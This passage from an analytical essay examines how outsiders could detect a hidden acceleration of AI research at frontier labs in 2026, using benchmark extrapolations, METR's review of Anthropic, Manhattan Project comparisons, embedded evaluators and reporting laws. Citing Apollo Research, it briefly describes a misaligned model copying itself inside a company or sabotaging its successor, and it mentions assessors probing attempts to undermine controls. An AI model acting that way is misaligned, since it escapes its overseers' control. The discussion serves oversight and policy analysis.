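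Benchmarks do provide a common scale, and outsiders used one to look for a speed-up in spring 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after it released Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump in benchmark scores into a time horizon, the length of a task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The jump corresponded to about 2.86 doublings. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so the estimate for Mythos Preview was:

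12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

METR's own measurement was "at least" 16 hours, because its tasks were too short to measure much longer time horizons. The 87-hour figure was therefore an extrapolation that assumed the old relationship between benchmark scores and time horizons still held.

The jump looked less important after the next model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year on its index. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, but by Anthropic's figures Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it. Todd pointed out that Mythos Preview was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress by much. That was a reasonable reading of the public evidence in May, though METR's later finding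 about compute is evidence against his explanation.

By a rough estimate from the same figures, a lab that doubled its rate of progress from 13.6 points a year would rise above the old trend by about 1.1 points a month. It would need about five months to open a gap as large as Mythos Preview's, and outsiders would see the gap only when the lab released a model.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of its unreleased models between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. Including more of the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model,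 to about 1.9.

### What the labs report about themselves

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI systems speed up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. In September it published some of that evidence, saying that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes this as one of three measures for communicating the pace of AI development. The other two concern how the company supervises its agents and how it divides computing power between safety and other research.

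凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) (Claude already leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research) explains how Anthropic calculated the figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded them from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for full autonomy. "Leads" is level 4, at which the model does most of a task from general instructions while a human supervises. No work reached level 5, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of it. An outsider cannot repeat the measurement without the records, and it relied on a version of Claude to grade Claude's contribution.

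The figure also measures Claude's share of the work, which is different from the speed of the whole. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose f is 0.26 and Claude does that work instantly. The overall speed-up is then 1/0.74, or about 1.35. A lab could reach 1.9 only if the work that humans still led also became faster. For example, it would reach 1.9 if 90 per cent of the work went about 2.1 times as fast while the rest stayed the same. If Claude did its 26 per cent no faster than people had, the company would gain no speed from it. The formula assumes that f is a share of working time and that tasks are done one after another. Anthropic counted tasks rather than time, so the comparison is only rough.

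Surveys of staff have a similar problem. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. If half the company's work became 12 times as fast and the rest did not change, the formula would give an overall speed-up of about 1.8. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had given their answers little thought. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated estimates of their own productivity.

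Sceptics doubt that such figures amount to a general speed-up. Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, wrote in June that Anthropic had shown only faster coding, under human control. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, asked in a September essay where the "intelligence explosion" was, and judged that OpenAI's models had made little progress on real research tasks. METR's estimate partly addresses Marcus's objection, because it is based on benchmark scores rather than the amount of code. But the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on research that is harder to judge. METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam's argument concerned OpenAI, which could have stalled on research tasks while Anthropic sped up.

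Anthropic also told the public less than it knew. Its August Risk Report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called that more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

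Other labs have given outsiders less information. The blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that in October Google's co-founder Sergey Brin described the company as "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The same post says that in November OpenAI gave a new model a "High" rating for self-improvement. An outsider could not calculate a speed-up from either statement.

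The table shows when information about Anthropic's speed-up became public. It counts from October 2025, the month from which METR measures the faster trend. The speed-up may have been gradual, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part at first.

| Date | What became public | Months since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Anthropic reports "early signs" that AI is speeding up AI research | 7 |
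| August 2026 | Anthropic calls its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast | 10 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic publishes the 26 per cent figure, and an acceleration of at least 1.5 with its Opus 5.5 model | 11 |
| November 2026 | METR estimates an acceleration of about 2 | 13 |

The table's first entry comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and thezvi gives the figure published with Opus 5.5. METR's estimate is the only independent one, and it covers one company at one time, so there is still no independent series showing how the rate changes from quarter to quarter. Forecasts did not help outsiders much either. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

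Detecting a secret speed-up would also probably take longer than seven to thirteen months, because every entry in the table depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Without that cooperation, outsiders would have relied mainly on the company's released models, in which the change still looked like a single jump.

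## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Writers often compare AI with the Manhattan Project, usually to call for a crash programme. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) objects that the bomb was a special case. Physicists had already worked out most of the science, the technical problem was clear, the leading experts worked together, money was almost unlimited and everyone feared Germany. These differences mainly affect whether a crash programme would succeed. Two also affect how easily an outsider could detect AI progress. A bomb has a clear test of success, and companies seeking profit have different reasons for secrecy than an army does.

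### Hiding a programme and hiding its speed

In 1942 the secret was that a bomb programme existed, so one good piece of evidence could expose it. Frontier labs are already known to be developing AI, so the secret would be that their progress had sped up, which a single observation rarely reveals.

An outsider needs at least three dated scores on the same test to measure a change in a lab's rate of progress, and small errors in those scores can distort the result greatly. Suppose a lab improves at a steady 13.6 points a year, Anthropic's earlier rate on its index, and an outsider has three scores a year apart. If the second score is 2 points too low and the third 2 points too high, the lab appears to gain 11.6 points in the first year and 17.6 in the second. Its progress seems to have sped up by a factor of 1.5, although its rate hasn't changed. If the scores are only six months apart, the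 same errors produce an apparent speedup of 2.25, so an earlier estimate is less reliable.

"Speed" can also mean several things, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. A lab's models improve because it trains them with more compute and because it finds better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Let c be the yearly progress from compute and a the yearly progress from algorithms. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, algorithms must now supply 2(c + a) − c, or c + 2a. They are then improving faster than before by a factor of:

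(c + 2a) / a = 2 + c/a

The factor is 3 if compute previously contributed as much as algorithms, and 2.5 if it contributed half as much. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5–3, then widens it to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Speeding up that progress 2 to 3 times therefore requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labour must speed up roughly 10 times.

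A lab could therefore truthfully call its researchers 10 times as fast, its algorithms 3 times as fast or its models twice as fast. Someone who mistook the figure for researchers for the one for models would overstate the models' speedup by a factor of five. Cotra's numbers rest on simple assumptions, and they cannot confirm METR's estimate because they start from it.

The American analysts who in 1949 expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 are a closer precedent than Flerov. They knew the programme existed but misjudged its pace by nearly four years because they put too much weight on a supposed shortage of ore. An outsider who judged AI progress only by training compute could make a similar mistake. But the analysts soon learned of their error when the Soviet Union tested a bomb, and AI research has no obvious equivalent to such a test. Martin and Halina point out that everyone on the Manhattan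 Project knew after the first test that they had succeeded, whereas researchers do not agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence.

A lab can define its own threshold, but people may still disagree about whether the lab has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold is roughly the point at which AI makes its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate they achieved before AI contributed much to the research. In August 2026, Anthropic did not believe that it had reached this point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. METR's team also had some disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

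A defender of the 1942 comparison could reply that a lab can hide particular models as well as its pace. The Indian Express reports that METR knew Anthropic's three unreleased models only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Whether such a model exists is a yes-or-no question, like the one Flerov asked. Once Soviet intelligence knew about the American programme, it also had to ask about pace, as it did in its questions to New York in April 1942.

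### What a delay costs

A delay of many months is more costly if the hidden activity is moving quickly. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both reported that the length of task that AI models can complete was doubling about every four months. Over a delay of L months, task length would therefore grow by a factor of:

2^(L/4)

American physicists began to withhold papers systematically in mid-1940. Flerov noticed about 20 months later, in early 1942, and the Soviet order to resume research came 27 months after the withholding began. At the AI rate of one doubling every four months, 20 months is 5 doublings, a factor of 32, and 27 months is 6.75 doublings, a factor of about 108. The MAUD report reached Moscow in three months, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.7.

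Outsiders would already expect most of that growth. They would miss only the extra growth at a lab that is improving faster than they assume. If the lab improves m times as fast as they assume, they underestimate its task length by a factor of 2^((m − 1)L/4). At m = 2 this equals the whole growth factor in the table, and at m = 1.5 it is the square root of that factor.

| Delay | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length | Underestimate at m = 1.5 |
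|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld papers to Flerov's inference | 20 | 5 | 32 | 5.7 |
| Withheld papers to Soviet order | 27 | 6.75 | 108 | 10 |
| MAUD report to its arrival in Moscow | 3 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| MAUD report to Soviet order | 14 | 3.5 | 11 | 3.4 |
| Start of Anthropic's faster trend to METR's estimate | 13 | 3.25 | 9.5 | 3.1 |

The starting date matters as much as the doubling time. If we count from December 1941, when the Americans decided to expand the programme, Flerov's letter to Stalin came only one doubling late.

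Most of the Soviet delay also came after the theft. Eleven months passed between the MAUD report's arrival and the order, which would mean a 6.7-fold increase at the AI rate. Believing the report sooner would therefore have saved far more time than stealing it faster.

Task length is only a rough proxy for research speed. A model that can complete tasks twice as long does not make a lab twice as fast, because experiments still take time and people still choose which ones to run. The calculation also assumes the four-month doubling continues.

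A delay need not decide the outcome. The Soviet project did not become urgent until 1945, and acting in 1940 would still have left it short of uranium and factories. An equally long delay in AI would be much worse if each generation of models sped up work on the next, as Eth and Davidson think it might. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop this within 12 months, but said in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed some evidence. If ideas become harder to find faster than AI can speed up the search, a year of secrecy would give a smaller advantage.

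### Factories, computers and stolen files

The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants that it could not hide completely. Hanford and Oak Ridge took about 80 per cent of the $2 billion, and Los Alamos only 4 per cent (Wellerstein, 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). Scientists could design a bomb in an isolated town, but they needed a large industry to make its uranium and plutonium.

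A lab that speeds up by finding better algorithms doesn't need a new kind of facility. It can use the computers it already owns or rents, which outsiders know about. When Martin and Halina wrote, no AI project came near the cost of the Manhattan Project, which they put at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. That difference has disappeared. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing infrastructure. The spending makes data centres easy to notice, but it doesn't reveal what the labs do inside them.

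This difference has limits. If Cotra is right that experiments matter about as much as labour, a lab cannot speed up its research indefinitely without more compute for experiments. Thousands of AI researchers would also need chips to run on. A lab that moved many chips from serving customers to research might have to ration its services or raise prices. Customers would notice, but they could not tell whether the cause was research or ordinary demand.

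Theft also works differently with AI. The Soviet Union had the MAUD report in October 1941 but took almost eight more years to test a bomb, because it still had to obtain uranium and build a reactor. An AI model consists of weights, the numbers that a lab sets during training. AI Frontiers notes that someone with unrestricted access could easily copy the weights, even if they take up terabytes. A thief with enough suitable computers could then run the model immediately.

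A stolen model would also be easier to verify than a stolen report. Beria suspected that the British documents were a trap, and physicists needed months to check some of them. A thief could test a stolen model on difficult tasks. A deceiver might plant an old or weakened model, but not one better than the lab's best.

One stolen model would still reveal little about how fast the lab is progressing, and its weights do not contain a description of the research that produced it. The advantage of having it would also fade. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, then a year after the theft the lab's newest model could handle tasks eight times as long as the stolen one could. A bomb design stays useful for much longer. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 followed the American plutonium design of 1945.

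Secrecy in the 1940s often failed against the people it was meant to stop. Wellerstein observes that it kept out Congress and the American public but not Stalin. An AI lab could similarly lose its methods to a foreign government while the public remained unaware that anything had changed. The comparison holds here even though the bomb project depended on factories and an AI lab's methods can be stored in files.

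### Reasons to advertise and reasons to hide

The Manhattan Project had nothing to sell. According to Wellerstein, Vannevar Bush, who supervised wartime science for Roosevelt, told the president that defending the budget before Congress would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the work, so the early money came from funds the president controlled. AI companies, however, need customers and investors, who want to hear about progress. A company that kept all its best models secret would lose sales to its competitors.

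Selling shares can even force a disclosure. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold appeared in its S-1, the document that an American company files before offering shares to the public, so nobody had to infer it from missing papers. But a lab that needs money may also exaggerate its progress to attract investors, so a company's boast is weaker evidence than an admission that might hurt it.

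Anthropic's public risk report erred in the other direction: METR found that it understated the acceleration. A lab may be cautious because crossing its own threshold has consequences. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic planned to have better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its internal work in place by the time it crossed its threshold. There is no evidence that this influenced what Anthropic published, but a lab in that position benefits from staying just below the threshold.

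Labs have other reasons to hold models back. They can use a better model in their own research while competitors work without it. They may also fear that a competitor will copy a model through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's answers. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. Some models also fail safety tests. A lab that delays a release for any of these reasons may still use the model itself.

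Researchers had warned about this gap before 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites a January 2025 METR article on the danger of models before public release and Apollo's own primer on internal deployment. Apollo argues that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could copy itself inside a company or sabotage its successor long before release. Testers who see only the finished model would be too late. A speed-up is also hard to detect, because a model can do its most important research before outsiders can test it.

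Commercial incentives make permanent secrecy unlikely but still allow temporary secrecy. When METR published its report in November, the earliest of Anthropic's three unreleased models had been finished for around four months, or one doubling time.

### What evaluators, audits and reporting laws would reveal

Outsiders would not have to guess about AI progress if labs showed them dated internal results. Flerov could not have asked for such access, because no government would have let a Soviet physicist inspect a secret bomb project. AI companies operate openly, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit outside evaluators.

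METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence of what such access can achieve. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic removed material and whether the findings depended on it. Readers therefore know the conclusion and how much evidence they cannot see, but they cannot check the reasoning.

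That study began before Anthropic's September pledge and was separate from it. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give another METR team the kind of access an employee has. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it cannot share publicly, and a reader would need both to work out what was causing a speed-up.

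OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November, none of which will measure how fast the company is progressing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for models that try to undermine OpenAI's controls. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results, and test the company's monitoring. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

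METR could learn something about pace from the versions of the model saved during that run, but one run would not show how long OpenAI took to develop its methods. Staff might tell the assessors more about pace, although OpenAI restricts those conversations. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

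Publication is also limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which it cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses. Mowshowitz was more encouraged by OpenAI's release, later in November, of data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A dated series like this could help outsiders look for a change in pace, though predicting text well is different from doing research well.

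New laws are more dependable than voluntary access, but they focus on safety. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own use of models. Under current guidance, these summaries are due every quarter.

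That provision is the most relevant to detecting a secret speed-up, because it applies before a model is released. If a company described a faster pace of research in a summary, the state would learn of it within about three months. But the law requires reporting on catastrophic risk, so a company that judged the risk low could say little about speed. The separate duty to report safety incidents, usually within 72 hours, would not help, since faster research is not an incident.

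Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says the Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. The audits start in 2028, at least 13 months after OpenAI announced its assessors. An auditor would check whether a company complies with the law and follows its own safety rules. If those rules include a threshold for the speed of research, as Anthropic's do, the auditor may have to ask how the company measured that speed. The auditor would have less reason to ask a company with no such threshold.

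California also protects employees who report dangers, and New York's attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit on 17 November and encouraged people in the industry to submit complaints, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Suppose this raised each person's yearly chance of speaking up from 1 to 3 per cent. If 20 people knew a secret and decided independently, the chance that at least one disclosed it within a year would rise from 18 to 46 per cent. But improving a model quickly is legal, so an employee would probably have to complain about a danger or a false statement rather than about speed.

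Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can choose what documents and information to request from companies that offer general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that do not comply. It could ask for dated internal test scores if it needed them to check that a company was obeying the Act. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so a lab might dispute a request about a model it used only for research. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets, so if it learned that a lab had doubled its speed, it might not be free to tell anyone else.
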